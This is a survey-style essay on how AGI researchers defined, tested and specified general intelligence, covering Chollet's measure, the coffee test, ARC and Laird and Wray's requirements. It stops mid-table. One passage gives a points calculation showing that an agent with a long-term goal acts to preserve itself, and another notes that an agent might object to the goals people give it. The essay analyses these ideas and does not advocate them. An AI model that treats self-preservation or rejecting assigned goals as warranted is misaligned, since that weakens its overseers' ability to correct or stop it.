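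Hibbard wanted to take the weights from the physical world. He suggested writing environments as programs in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, and setting a minimum and a maximum length so that a few very short programs couldn't dominate the score. In short programs of this kind, a small change in an agent's action usually causes a small change in the result. If pushing a little harder moves an object a little further, an agent can learn from similar cases, as people do.

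Goertzel instead proposed the "embodied communication prior" in the first of the three papers introduced in Goertzel (2009), *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*. Under this prior, a thing is simple if it is easy to communicate within a community of agents that have bodies. Such agents share their surroundings, so they can point and demonstrate as well as talk. Tying a bowline takes a minute to show, though a program that simulated the rope would be long. A rotation in seventeen dimensions takes only a few lines of code, but nobody can point at one. A prior based on Kolmogorov complexity therefore gives the rotation more weight than the knot, while the embodied communication prior gives it less.

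The proposal rests on the claim, as Goertzel and Monroe summarise it, that human intelligence evolved largely because people had to deal with one another in a shared world of perception and movement. They argue that, under these weights, processes that handle memories of events, facts, skills and sensations in roughly the human way are simple. Goertzel used this to argue that a general intelligence needs distinct but interacting systems for different kinds of knowledge.

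Goertzel hoped to avoid both excessive mathematical generality and excessive anthropomorphism. The prior avoids the first, but how far it avoids the second depends on the community. Dolphins also have bodies and communicate, but they have no hands, so they would find a bowline very hard to demonstrate. If the community is human, the weights suit a household robot, which mostly does things that people show each other. They suit a system that designs proteins much less well, because little of its work is easy to point at. Hibbard's numerical environments would probably be a fairer test of that system.

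## Transferring knowledge to problems the designers did not foresee

A system is broad by Goertzel's measure if it does about equally well in many contexts, regardless of how it acquired its abilities. Anyone could therefore build a very broad system by combining separate programs, one for each context, but few people in the AGI community would have called the result a general intelligence.

Luke Muehlhauser imagined such a system in *What is AGI?*, which he wrote in 2013 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked. In his example, a team combined many of the best narrow programs of the day into a "Kludge AI" (a kludge is a clumsy patchwork that more or less works). It would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. Google's head of research, Alfred Spector, had seriously suggested something similar. He thought the company's store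 of facts, language software and neural networks would become intelligent if Google combined them and people kept giving feedback.

Muehlhauser noticed two similarities between the Kludge AI and a person. People are also bad or mediocre at most tasks and excellent at only a few, and the Kludge AI would probably have something like a g factor. If several copies ran on computers of different speeds, the faster copies would do better at many tasks, so scores on those tasks would be correlated. This is a good reason not to read too much into g, because the correlations would come from the hardware, even though the software had no general ability.

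He still denied that the Kludge AI was generally intelligent, because it might be unable to solve a more or less arbitrary problem or to apply what it had learned in one domain to another. For example, it could play a newly invented card game only if one of its programs happened to fit.

### The ability to learn anything

Voss's definition excludes the Kludge AI most directly. Voss described general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything", by which he meant the domain-independent skills needed to acquire knowledge and abilities in a wide range of domains. Acquiring skills, improving them and applying them sensibly count as general intelligence, but merely having them does not. A baby who can do almost nothing therefore has more general intelligence than a program that contains an encyclopaedia but never learns. Voss concluded that much of the effort going into huge knowledge databases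 would be wasted, because an AGI could gather most of that knowledge itself and keep it up to date.

He also wanted the learning to be autonomous. Teachers may speed it up, but the system must be able to learn without them. He argued that when people select and format the data before a program gets it, some of the intelligence is in the people and not in the software.

Voss admitted that generality puts a system at a large disadvantage on specific tasks. If IBM had also designed Deep Blue to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose diseases, it would not have become chess champion, other things being equal. So a general system may well lose to a specialist at the specialist's task, and a contest at that task can't show which is more general.

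Since no real system can learn everything, "anything" can't be literal. Voss added "in principle", but this makes the definition rather weak. A program that tries every possible strategy until one works can also learn a great deal in principle, even if it takes centuries. Voss's short definition has no condition about speed, though he clearly didn't want to include such a program. He rejected evolutionary methods partly because they need more data or trials than everyday problems provide.

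In their preface, Goertzel and Pennachin required an AGI to learn to solve new problems that it didn't know about when it was created. These problems have to be of a new kind, since a chess program faces positions in almost every game that nobody has seen before, but the preface doesn't specify how different they must be. The condition works better if the problems also have to be new to the designers. A lift leaves the factory with no information about any particular fire, but if its designers wrote a routine for fires, it responds well to one because of their foresight.

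### Efficient cross-domain optimisation

Yudkowsky put speed and cost into the definition itself. According to *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, his blog post on the subject came out on 28 October 2008. He later set out the definition in three steps, as Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, explains:

1. Optimisation is steering the future towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. Deep Blue steered the chessboard towards positions in which it had won, although Garry Kasparov was trying to steer it elsewhere. The higher the ranking, the fewer outcomes qualify, so a powerful optimiser can hit a very small target.
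2. Cross-domain optimisation works in many different fields. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure.
3. Efficient optimisation does this quickly and with little computation. Natural selection is powerful and works across domains, since it produced both the bee and the beaver, but human engineers are far faster.

Adding "cross-domain" excludes Deep Blue, and adding "efficient" excludes natural selection. It is less obvious what excludes the Kludge AI, which optimises in many domains and may do so with few resources. The 2008 post's summary measures intelligence by dividing optimisation power by either the resources needed or the amount of optimisation that had already gone into the system. The Kludge AI does badly on the second measure because its programmers did most of the optimisation in advance. But Yudkowsky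 gave no way to measure that prior optimisation, and dividing by resources alone has the same problem as Goertzel's efficiency formula, which can rank a trivial program above a good one.

The definition doesn't strictly require transfer, although the dam with a honeycomb structure is an example of it. A system that learned about hives and dams separately, and quickly enough, would also meet the definition. Yudkowsky thought people are efficient because they can reason about whole classes of designs without trying each one, but he treated this as a hypothesis about people and kept it out of the definition.

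Yudkowsky didn't insist on the definition either. He presented it as part of his own theory, and compared defining intelligence prematurely to defining fire as the release of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once wrongly believed in. He argued that someone who wants to know why fire is hot should start by pointing at a fire. Similarly, when asking whether an AI could improve itself explosively, he preferred to point at the "smartish stuff coming out of brains" that lets people play chess and discover gravity. This approach is sensible for asking what powerful machines might do, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a bundle of narrow programs is getting closer to that kind of intelligence.

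### Novelty, reuse and few examples

These definitions tend to run together three abilities: coping with a kind of problem that nobody prepared the system for, using what it learned on one problem to do better on another, and learning from few examples. Often they do go together. A tennis player who watches two points of a racket game invented last week, and then plays it tolerably, has all three. But each can occur without the others:

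- Coping with novelty: a program gets a video game that its designers have never heard of. It starts with random moves and an empty memory, and after ten million rounds it plays well. It has reused nothing from any other game, and it needed an enormous number of examples.
- Reusing old knowledge: engineers take a speech recogniser trained on Spanish and continue its training on Portuguese. It needs thousands of hours of recordings, though fewer than if it had started from nothing. The engineers planned the whole thing, so the problem is not one that nobody foresaw.
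- Learning from few examples: a newly hatched gosling learns which animal to follow from a brief encounter. It has no earlier lessons to reuse, and evolution has prepared it for exactly this problem. Biologists call this imprinting, and Voss cites it as learning of very limited scope that lasts.

Only the second ability is transfer in the strict sense. Voss's short definition and the preface are mainly about novelty, although Voss also wanted learning to be cumulative, which involves reusing earlier knowledge. Yudkowsky's efficiency criterion favours systems that need few examples, since trials take time and computation. Demonstrating one of these abilities doesn't demonstrate the other two, so researchers have to specify which of them a test of AGI is meant to measure.

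### Why Watson needed more than education

*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), the roadmap that grew out of the October 2009 workshop, uses two IBM machines, Deep Blue and Watson, as its examples of narrow AI. Deep Blue needed new code for anything but chess. Watson is the more interesting case because its subject matter was hardly narrow. In early 2011 it beat two all-time champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where the questions can be about almost anything.

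To use the same technology in insurance or a call centre, engineers would have had to reprogram much of Watson, not just educate it. People would also have had to score relevant data by hand. The roadmap compares this to performing brain surgery on a person every time they face a new sort of task.

The comparison fits the reprogramming better than the scoring. Somebody who marks thousands of sample answers as good or bad does roughly what a teacher does. The difference between educating a system and rebuilding it is therefore one of degree, and depends on how much of the work the system does itself. Adams and colleagues also mention that Watson got a question about Chicago's two airports wrong that any frequent flier in the US could have answered. This is weaker evidence, because a clever person who had never flown to Chicago might have got it wrong too.

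Their remarks about self-driving cars illustrate the distinction. Much of the design of a car that could cross a desert course was probably useful for a later competition in city driving, but the engineers had to rethink the tasks for the new environment. The engineers, rather than the car, transferred the knowledge from one problem to the other.

### Jobs, coffee and a university degree

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which AI programs would pass by being able to do the jobs people ordinarily do. In a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, progress is measured by the fraction of jobs the programs could do. Nilsson's lecture slides list sample jobs, including receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner. He required only that machines be able to do these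 jobs, not that anyone actually give them to machines, since many of the jobs will probably disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did.

Nilsson's employment test measures economic usefulness across a very wide range of jobs, but a few thousand special-purpose programs could pass it without any of them learning anything. Nilsson instead wanted a general-purpose "educable" system, with a minimal though still extensive set of built-in abilities, that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. The test doesn't measure how much teaching a system needs. It could do so if testers chose the job after the developers had finished and recorded how much instruction the system then required.

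Muehlhauser, who leaned towards Nilsson's test, suggested listing important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and practical parts of the US commercial driving test. He conceded that this is a little unfair, since probably no single person could pass them all. The bigger problem is that human exams assume abilities that a machine may lack. Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, warns that people developed such tests to compare humans or judge whether a person is suitable, and that they can mislead when the candidate is a machine. A written driving test doesn't check whether the candidate can recognise a cyclist, because almost everyone who can read the test can do that.

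The coffee test began with a doubt. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, told an interviewer in 2007 that he doubted any robot would ever manage to enter a strange house and make coffee there. Adams and colleagues turned this into a procedure:

1. The robot starts at the front door of an ordinary home whose owner has agreed to the test but has no connection with the developers and no special knowledge of robotics.
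2. It rings or knocks, explains itself and enters if invited. It also has to respond properly if nobody is at home or it has come to the wrong door.
3. It finds the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, makes the coffee to the owner's taste and serves it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

This test measures whether a system can coordinate sight, speech, movement and planning in an unfamiliar place, where it must find problems as well as solve them. The authors estimate that a ten-year-old could pass in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice. They also claim that cheating would be extremely difficult, because the only reasonably economical way to pass would be to build a robot that could learn any similar chore.

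That claim is too confident. Muehlhauser points out that a computer scientist in the 1960s might have taken a self-driving car as a sign of AGI, but Google built one with what he calls "cheats", such as precisely mapping almost every road in the country beforehand. A company with enough money could have its robots practise in many thousands of kitchens. They might then make excellent coffee everywhere but be unable to iron a shirt. Foresight Institute's *AI* treats the test more modestly, as a simple way to describe the complexity and adaptability a household robot would need.

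Goertzel suggested a harder test in 2012, in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and gets its degree. This comes closer to Voss's definition because studying involves learning. But the degree only certifies what a student can do at the end. A system that already had the whole syllabus in memory could graduate without learning anything, so the examiners would need to test it before each course as well as after.

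### The seven scenarios and the big switch

The roadmap has seven scenarios, apparently counting the coffee test and Nilsson's test. The table lists the other five, with a possible shortcut for each.

| Scenario | What the system has to do | What this measures | How a narrow system might pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | Learn games unknown to its developers from the picture, sound and score | Learning in varied environments | The new games are similar enough to old ones for ready-made tactics to work |
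| Preschool | Build with blocks, play ball, talk and act, as a robot or on a screen | A young child's mixture of abilities | It has a separate routine for each activity |
| Reading | Work through the school reading curriculum and sit the children's tests | Understanding of words and pictures, up to judging an author's purpose | It already has the books and typical answers in memory |
| Stories and scenes | Retell a film in words, or turn a story into a film | The connection between perception and language | It describes each shot correctly without following the plot |
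| High school | Attend a real class as an avatar | Academic progress, approach to problems and social behaviour | It combines a solver for each subject with stock phrases for the classmates |

The video-game scenario is the only one of these five that explicitly requires tasks the developers have not seen. In the school scenario, by contrast, hidden staff may handle speech and gesture recognition so that researchers can study higher abilities before solving the lower ones. This is practical, but it makes it harder to tell whether the test is measuring the system's ability or the staff's.

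Adams and colleagues recognised that developers could handle a long list of tasks by writing a narrow program for each and, as with the Kludge AI, adding a "big switch statement", code that selects the right program for the task. They proposed using a few dozen closely related, fairly broad tasks in a setting that nobody fixes in advance, such as any preschool rather than a particular one. They also argued that many of the abilities on their list involve learning, so the switch would at least choose among programs that can learn a good deal.

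One of their sample tasks does measure learning itself. A virtual child has to learn to build a block pyramid faster with spoken instructions, demonstrations and rewards than with demonstrations and rewards alone. The task tests for the difference the instructions make, which a program can't produce by retrieving stored pyramids. If more of the tasks had compared two conditions this way, a big switch would have been much less of a threat.

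### Half the abilities, but how far along?

In a later survey, Goertzel (2014) concluded that testing for full human-level AGI may be fairly straightforward, for example by seeing whether a robot can graduate, but that measures of partial progress remained controversial. The roadmap offers only a rule of thumb, based on 14 areas of competence that range from perception and memory to emotion and counting. A system that does well in a quarter of these areas, in several scenarios, represents interesting progress. If it does well in half, its creators could claim very substantial progress, and at 90% they would be close to human-level AGI.

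Suppose one team has a robot that sees, moves and handles tools, another has a program that reasons, converses and plans, and each covers seven areas. They rank equally under the rule, but nobody knows which could more easily acquire the rest. John Laird and Robert Wray, whose list of requirements the roadmap adapts, had warned that a design that meets some requirements may be impossible to extend to the others without losing abilities it already has. The seven areas each team has covered may also be the easier half.

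The community also disagreed about the order in which to develop competences. Researchers in developmental robotics expected perception and movement to come before language, while those who worked with logic usually started with language and inference. A scale that gave more credit for either starting point would have favoured one side, so the roadmap deliberately imposes no order. Its authors also doubted that their list of competences was necessary or sufficient for general intelligence.

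Experience with chess showed that performance on a task that requires general intelligence in people is weak evidence of general intelligence in a machine when nobody accounts for what the programmers put in. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort, but they cautioned that there might be some trick to it, as different from human thinking as the wheel is from the leg. As late as 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good expected a program of grandmaster strength to bring people very close to an ultra-intelligent machine. Deep Blue later justified the earlier caution by using such a trick.

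### Counting what a system starts with

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, built this correction into a definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). His starting point was that developers can "buy" any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data, and that bought skill reveals nothing about how well the system generalises. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests he devised, still uses his definition, by which intelligence is "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account three further quantities. Slightly simplified, a task on which the system reaches the required skill contributes

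value of the skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks in the scope. The three quantities are:

- Priors: how much of a solution the system already contains before it begins.
- Experience: how much relevant information it gets during training.
- Generalisation difficulty: how much of a solution is still missing from the best program for the training situations alone. If the final test merely repeats the training, this is zero and the task contributes nothing.

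Chollet measures all three with Kolmogorov complexity, as shares of the shortest program that has the required skill. For example, three programs might learn to play an unfamiliar card game equally well. Two start with the same built-in knowledge, but one needs 50 practice games and the other needs 5,000, so the one that needs 50 is more intelligent. The third needs only five games, but its programmers wrote most of the strategy into it, so its priors are high and it had little left to work out.

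The formula avoids the worst flaw of earlier attempts to divide by effort, which was that a program could score well by doing almost nothing with almost no effort. Under this formula, such a program scores badly because it never reaches the required skill. The Kludge AI also scores badly, as Yudkowsky intended when he proposed counting prior optimisation.

Chollet's definition of intelligence gives less credit for reusing knowledge. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) restates it as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and structural priors needed. On this reading, existing knowledge lowers the score for a given speed of learning, whether a programmer supplied that knowledge or the system learned it earlier. Someone who speaks Spanish will learn Portuguese quickly but earn little credit for it, because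 Spanish is such a large head start. The definition therefore rewards coping with novelty and learning from few examples, and corrects for much of what people ordinarily mean by transfer. That makes sense if one wants to isolate the ability to learn, but an employer hires an experienced person for that head start.

According to the same work, a more intelligent system must also be more general, because it can acquire a broader range of skills. This follows only if the scope is broad. A program that learned every new board game from a few matches but was hopeless at anything else would score very well if the scope contained only board games. Somebody has to choose the scope and the value of each skill, as with the weights in Goertzel's formulas.

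*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions whether the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" comes down to efficient learning, although it accepts that such learning is one sign of intelligence. A more practical obstacle is measuring how much a person or a large neural network already knows about a task, since Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable and nobody can inspect a brain to determine its priors.

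Chollet's practical substitute was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, the first in a series of tests on which AI systems have since improved greatly. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Showing only a few pairs limits experience within the puzzle, and the puzzles are meant to need only basic ideas such as objects and counting, which limits how much other prior knowledge can help. ARC Prize accordingly defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of people, and expects it to adapt to problems its developers did not anticipate. But once a type of puzzle is public, developers can generate thousands of similar ones and train on them, so a high score may again partly reflect practice rather than efficient learning. The organisers can keep the final puzzles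 secret, but they also have to keep inventing new kinds of puzzle that nobody has practised.

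## Which properties all general intelligences share

Chollet's formula measures how efficiently a system learns, but not what the system needs inside it to learn that way. Anyone who wants to build such a system has to know that too. If every general intelligence needs a memory for past events, for example, a team that leaves it out will fail. The AGI researchers therefore drew up lists of properties as well as definitions. Three of these lists overlap a good deal, but they are weaker evidence of a consensus than three independent lists would be. Goertzel wrote or co-wrote two of them, and he co-wrote the roadmap that adopted the third, by John Laird and Robert Wray, with slight changes.

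### Three lists

Goertzel and Pennachin took their list from psychology. In 2007 they wrote that an AGI that roughly emulates human general intelligence should be able to:

- solve problems without restriction to one domain, in the sense in which people can
- most probably, solve problems in some particular domains especially efficiently
- use its general and specialised abilities together, in a unified way
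- learn from its environment, from other intelligent systems and from teachers
- get better at new kinds of problem as it gains experience with them.

An outside observer could check most of these properties. The exception is "in a unified way", which describes inner design, and a bundle of separate programs might give the same answers as an integrated system. Goertzel and Pennachin wondered whether the whole list was "a little too anthropomorphic". One can imagine a system so good at general problem-solving that it needs no specialised abilities, though they left open whether anyone could build it. They were more certain that a system must be able to learn by itself, and build on what it has already learned, to be intelligent.

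In 2023, Goertzel listed eight points and wrote that there was reasonably broad agreement on them in the AI community. He cited no survey to support this.

| Goertzel's point | Kind of statement |
|---|---|
| A general intelligence can achieve various goals in various environments | Behaviour |
| It can handle problems quite different from those its creators anticipated | Behaviour |
| It can transfer knowledge from one problem or context to another | Behaviour |
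| Unlimited generality is probably impossible with realistic resources | Limit |
| Any real system learns some things much more efficiently than others | Limit |
| People are more general than existing AI programs, and apparently than other animals | Description of people |
| General intelligence typically goes with traits such as reasoning, planning, language and self-preservation | Mixture, drawn largely from people |
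| People probably don't have the highest possible level of general intelligence | Description of people |

Only three of the eight points describe what a general system does. The point about traits lists 18, some of which overlap. For example, it lists reasoning as well as induction and deduction, which are kinds of reasoning. The traits can't all be necessary, because most of the AGI researchers would have granted some general intelligence to a dog, which has no language. Goertzel claims only that the traits typically go with intelligence. That is easy to defend, but an engineer can't use it to decide what to build.

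The most detailed list came from researchers who design cognitive architectures, which are fixed arrangements of memories and processes meant to support all of a system's mental abilities. In *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI*, Laird and Wray (2010) derived twelve requirements for an agent's design from eight characteristics of its situation. They hypothesised that human-level intelligence needs all twelve, and assumed that these would not be enough. Adams and colleagues adopted the list for their roadmap with a few changes.

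The work of a ship's cook has all eight characteristics. The galley is full of things that have parts and affect one another (C1), and the weather and the markets keep changing what she deals with (C2). Eggs take minutes, bread takes hours, and the stores have to last for weeks (C3). The crew help or get in her way (C4) and may want dishes she has never made (C5). She can act only with her two hands and can't see into every pot (C6). Her attention is limited (C7), and the job goes on for months (C8).

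The requirements describe what she needs to cope. The wording of R5 is unclear, and it is interpreted in the table as knowing a lot about some things and little about others.

| Requirement | The cook | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| R0: no reprogramming for new tasks | She can take up baking without anyone altering her brain | Behaviour |
| R1: a symbol system | She understands "no salt for the captain" the first time she hears it | Design |
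| R2: knowledge tied to a particular sense | She knows how burnt sugar smells | Design |
| R3: large bodies of diverse knowledge | She knows recipes, prices and the crew's habits | Design |
| R4: knowledge at different levels of generality | Fish spoils quickly, and this cod is from Monday | Design |
| R5: diverse levels of knowledge | She knows a lot about stews and very little about sushi | Design |
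| R6: beliefs independent of current perception | On deck, she still knows there are onions in the hold | Design |
| R7: rich, hierarchical control knowledge | She divides dinner into courses and each course into steps | Design |
| R8: knowledge about her own thinking | She knows she always underestimates potatoes | Design |
| R9: both quick and lengthy deliberation | She grabs a sliding pan at once, but spends an evening planning the stores | Design |
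| R10: diverse, comprehensive learning | She learns from books, from watching and from mistakes | Both |
| R11: incremental, online learning | She improves while she works | Both |

The requirements are based on human-level intelligence, although none of them refers to people. They may therefore not apply to a system with the general intelligence of a dog, or to one that is very capable in ways people are not.

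The three lists overlap mainly on behaviour. A general system copes with varied and unfamiliar problems, and it learns. Most of the other properties concern inner design or people, and these were the ones in dispute.

### What a system does and how it does it

Goertzel and Pennachin thought that a definition should not specify a system's internals, because intelligence is "about what, not how". But they allowed that any sufficiently intelligent system might need certain structures and processes. They wrote that psychology and AI were nowhere near settling this question. They noted that Wang's definition is not purely behavioural, since it depends on how a system deals with its shortage of knowledge and resources.

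A simple task shows how much the things a system must do can imply about how it works. A robot looking for a parcel passes a lamp as it enters a corridor. The lamp is red or green equally often. At the far end, where the robot can no longer see the lamp, the corridor divides. The parcel is on the left if the lamp was red and on the right if it was green. A robot that chooses only by what it sees at the junction will be right half the time. To do better, it has to carry one bit of information from the lamp. With eight colours and eight exits, it would need three bits.

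This does not prove R6, that a system needs beliefs independent of what it currently perceives, because a robot with no memory could also do the task. It could steer towards the left wall when it sees red and towards the right wall when it sees green, then follow the nearest wall and turn towards that side at the end. Its position in the corridor would record which colour it saw. The task therefore requires the information to persist somewhere, but not in any particular form, or even inside the robot.

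Limited resources imply more shared properties. A table that listed the right action for every possible series of 300 yes-or-no observations would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, more than the number of bits in the universe by Seth Lloyd's estimate. So any real system that runs for long has to treat many different histories as the same, which is a kind of generalisation. AIXI and Ned Block's giant table are exceptions only because they don't have to be physically built. What a system does, together with the fact that it has to fit in the physical world, can therefore imply something about how it works. But it implies general functions, such as keeping and compressing information, much more readily than a specific mechanism.

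Wang and colleagues proposed a good rule for judging claims that all general intelligences share a property. Researchers should copy a human process into a machine only if they can explain why all intelligent systems should have it. Preserving information passes this test, but the particular kinds of memory that psychologists find in people need a further argument.

Some recent authors reject the emphasis on behaviour entirely. *AGI as Second Being* (2025) objects that most accounts of AGI, including Legg and Hutter's, define it by breadth of function, and proposes conditions of "depth" about what kind of being a system is. But the AGI researchers were trying to explain problem-solving ability, and if two systems would act alike in every situation, a difference in depth can't make one of them better at solving problems. Depth may still matter for other reasons.

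### Whether there must be a symbol system

R1 goes back to a hypothesis that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon put forward in 1976. They held that nothing can act with general intelligence unless it is a physical symbol system, and that a physical symbol system has all the means it needs to do so. Such a system stores tokens that stand for things and combines them by rules into larger structures. Newell and Laird's Soar architecture, from the early 1980s, belongs to this tradition.

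The best argument for symbols is that they combine. With 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs, one can form 100 million sentences of the type "the cook fears the captain". A system that stores only those 1,100 words and a rule for combining them can represent all of these sentences, and it can tell "the cook fears the captain" from "the captain fears the cook". Without some such method, it would have to learn each sentence separately.

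But many in the AGI community were not building symbol systems. Voss and de Garis, for example, used neural networks. The designs described in Goertzel's 2014 survey include symbolic, emergentist, hybrid and universalist ones. Emergentists expect intelligence to arise from many simple units acting together, and universalists start from a mathematical ideal like AIXI. Adams and colleagues admitted that each school would probably have produced a slightly different list, and said theirs was not "set in stone".

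How much R1 excludes depends on what the roadmap means by "realize". It could mean that designers must build in the symbols and rules, or only that the finished system must be able to do what a symbol system does. A neural network that learned to combine words correctly would satisfy the second, weaker reading, and the argument from combination supports only that reading. Wang acknowledges that large language models have shown astonishing capability in many domains, and nobody wrote a grammar or a logic into them. So the stricter reading is hard to defend now, except by denying that these models are general.

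Designers could combine symbolic and numerical methods instead of choosing between symbols and networks. ACT-R, an architecture that psychologists use to model human thinking, represents knowledge as symbolic rules. If several rules fit the situation, equations estimate the benefit of each relative to the effort it requires, and the system applies the rule with the highest estimate. Other equations determine how quickly it can recall a fact.

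### Built-in modules and acquired specialities

Even if limited resources make some specialisation unavoidable, as Goertzel and Pennachin guessed, designers don't necessarily have to build the specialities in, because a system might learn them. A woman who has cooked at sea for twenty years, for example, became a specialist through experience.

The contributors to Wang and Goertzel's 2012 collection differed widely on how much to build into a system. Kristinn Thórisson wanted the designer to supply as little as possible, only "seeds" from which the system develops its own architecture and writes its own code. Itamar Arel proposed two modules, one for perception and one for action, both of which learn. Usef Faghihi and Stan Franklin used a more complicated set of modules taken from psychological theories.

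Researchers in Laird's tradition prefer more structure. According to *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022), one of the hardest problems is providing enough structure for coherent, purposeful behaviour while leaving the agent flexible enough to adapt to its tasks. Over the years, Soar's developers have added reinforcement learning, separate memories for events and facts, and a system for spatial and visual information. These additions don't necessarily show that a general problem-solver eventually needs such parts. Soar's structure was inspired by the human mind from the start, so it isn't surprising that it came to resemble one.

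Thórisson and Helgason (2012) reviewed cognitive architectures and found them very diverse at every level, from underlying assumptions to technology, although learning, reasoning, planning and memory seemed more common than other functions. This pattern is weaker evidence that a general system needs these four functions than it would be if designers had reached them independently, because most of the designers had learned about the mind from the same psychology.

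*Evolution of Domain-Generality* suggests that general mechanisms and specialised modules can work together. In its account of people and animals, general mechanisms, particularly those that control working memory, use information from the modules to solve new problems. This may well be right about animals, but engineers don't have to follow the same design, since evolution had to work with whatever modules were already there.

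Laird and Wray's original requirement R0 was "fixed structure for all tasks", which would have ruled out Thórisson's approach. In the roadmap, Adams and colleagues compromised by replacing it with the condition that new tasks must not require reprogramming. This lets a system change its own structure dramatically as it develops, as long as no programmer makes the changes. Replacing R0 was sensible because a fixed structure is only one way to avoid reprogramming.

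### Autonomy, self-preservation and feelings

Goertzel and Pennachin described an AGI as a system that controls itself autonomously, and they criticised Soar as a disembodied tool without real autonomy or self-understanding. "Autonomy" can mean that a system works out for itself how to reach a goal, or that it chooses the goal. Almost everyone in the community required the first. Voss, for example, wanted a system to improve its own cognitive ability through self-directed learning. He allowed for self-generated goals but didn't make them a condition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter's agent doesn't choose its ultimate goal.

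*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) calls this view the instrumentality thesis, meaning that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has. The paper points out that a definition could instead include the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing, and that an agent with this ability might object to the goals people gave it. Ordinary language is divided. People call a brilliant swindler intelligent, but they also speak of clever people who waste their lives, and often say that such people lack wisdom. Choosing ultimate goals seems to be an addition to what a system needs to solve unfamiliar problems.

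Self-preservation is among the 18 traits in Goertzel's 2023 list, but not among the five abilities of 2007 or the twelve requirements. A small calculation suggests why it might accompany intelligence without being part of it. A machine whose only goal is to earn points gets 1 a day by working carefully or 2 a day by working recklessly, but reckless work has a 5% chance of destroying it at the end of each day.

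- If the job lasts 100 days, careful work earns 100 points and reckless work about 40 on average. The machine takes care of itself.
- If the job lasts 10 days, careful work earns 10 points and reckless work about 16. The machine takes the risk.

The machine does not value its own survival, but it acts as if it did whenever surviving earns enough points. We should expect the same of any capable agent with a long-term goal, so self-preservation is a common result of intelligence. A definition of intelligence that also required self-preservation would wrongly exclude an agent that sacrifices itself when that is the best way to achieve its goal.

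The community disagreed more sharply about emotion and consciousness. In the 2012 collection, Joscha Bach argued that a model of intelligence must cover emotion. As Wang and Goertzel summarise his account, emotion arises when a system judges a situation in relation to its needs, and it then affects how the system responds, what it wants and how it uses its resources. Antonio Chella and Riccardo Manzotti went further and concluded that general intelligence requires consciousness. Richard Loosemore thought researchers first had to analyse the concept of consciousness to find out what could count as an explanation of it. In the same book, Hutter tried to capture the essence of intelligence without the messy details of the human mind.

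Bach can give the reason that Wang and colleagues ask for. Fear makes a sailor stop thinking about lunch and attend to a wave, and any system with limited attention needs some way to redirect it like this. But NARS already does something similar by changing its priorities, and few people would say that it is afraid. The argument therefore supports requiring a function that emotion serves in people. A list of required abilities can leave open the separate question of whether a machine with that function would feel anything. To show that consciousness itself is necessary, Chella and Manzotti would need to identify a task that no unconscious system could do with realistic resources.

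### One principle or many parts

Hutter and Wang each hoped to derive intelligence from a single principle, but they chose different ones. According to the AIXI project's description, quoted in Wang's online introduction, most, if not all, known facets of intelligence can be formulated as maximising some utility function. Wang's principle is adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. *Objective and Path*, a set of lecture notes from Wang's university, lists simplicity, elegance, consistency and identity as the advantages of defining intelligence by principles. These advantages are good reasons to hope for such a definition, but they aren't evidence that one exists.

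Wang and colleagues have a better argument, about transfer learning, learning from a single example and lifelong learning, which researchers often study separately. They argue that all of these would merge in a system whose learning follows no fixed procedure and depends on its whole history. If so, several items on the lists are the same item. But their position paper reports no experiments, so this remains a prediction.

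Yudkowsky and Goertzel expected a general intelligence to have many parts that depend on one another. Yudkowsky's chapter in the 2007 book distinguishes five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Goertzel believed that an AGI needs "cognitive synergy", in which different processes help each other solve problems. For example, a robot might find 10 of 100 hidden objects with memory alone, 10 with reasoning alone and 60 with both. The separate results total at most 20 objects, so at least 40 of the 60 are found only because the robot combines memory and reasoning.

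Synergy would explain why a half-finished AGI might perform badly even if its design is right, so developers could also use it to excuse poor results. Researchers can test the idea in a working system by switching off a part and measuring the loss, but nobody in the community had a system general enough for the result to settle the question.

General intelligence could rest on one principle and still require many parts. GreaterWrong's *general intelligence* combines the two ideas, suggesting that some set of factors, present in human brains but not in those of chimpanzees, adds up to a central ability to learn many domains.

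The practical disagreement is about how to build a general intelligence. Wang distinguishes three strategies. A hybrid project develops separate functions and then connects them, but they may not fit together. An integrated project designs the whole architecture before the modules, which requires dividing the mind up correctly in advance. A unified project extends a single core technique, which may prove too limited. Wang chose the unified strategy. Goertzel and Pennachin thought that simply connecting modules from different schools of AI would not work. In building Novamente, they found they had to reinvent most of the borrowed ideas to fit a common framework.

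### Five things to imitate

Some of these disputes lasted because the researchers wanted to build different things. The table lists the five targets Wang used to sort AGI projects, and its last column applies them to the dispute about feelings.

| Target | What the machine should share with people | Examples Wang gives | Does it need feelings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | The workings of the brain | Hierarchical Temporal Memory, a model based on the neocortex | Yes, if the brain structures it copies produce them |
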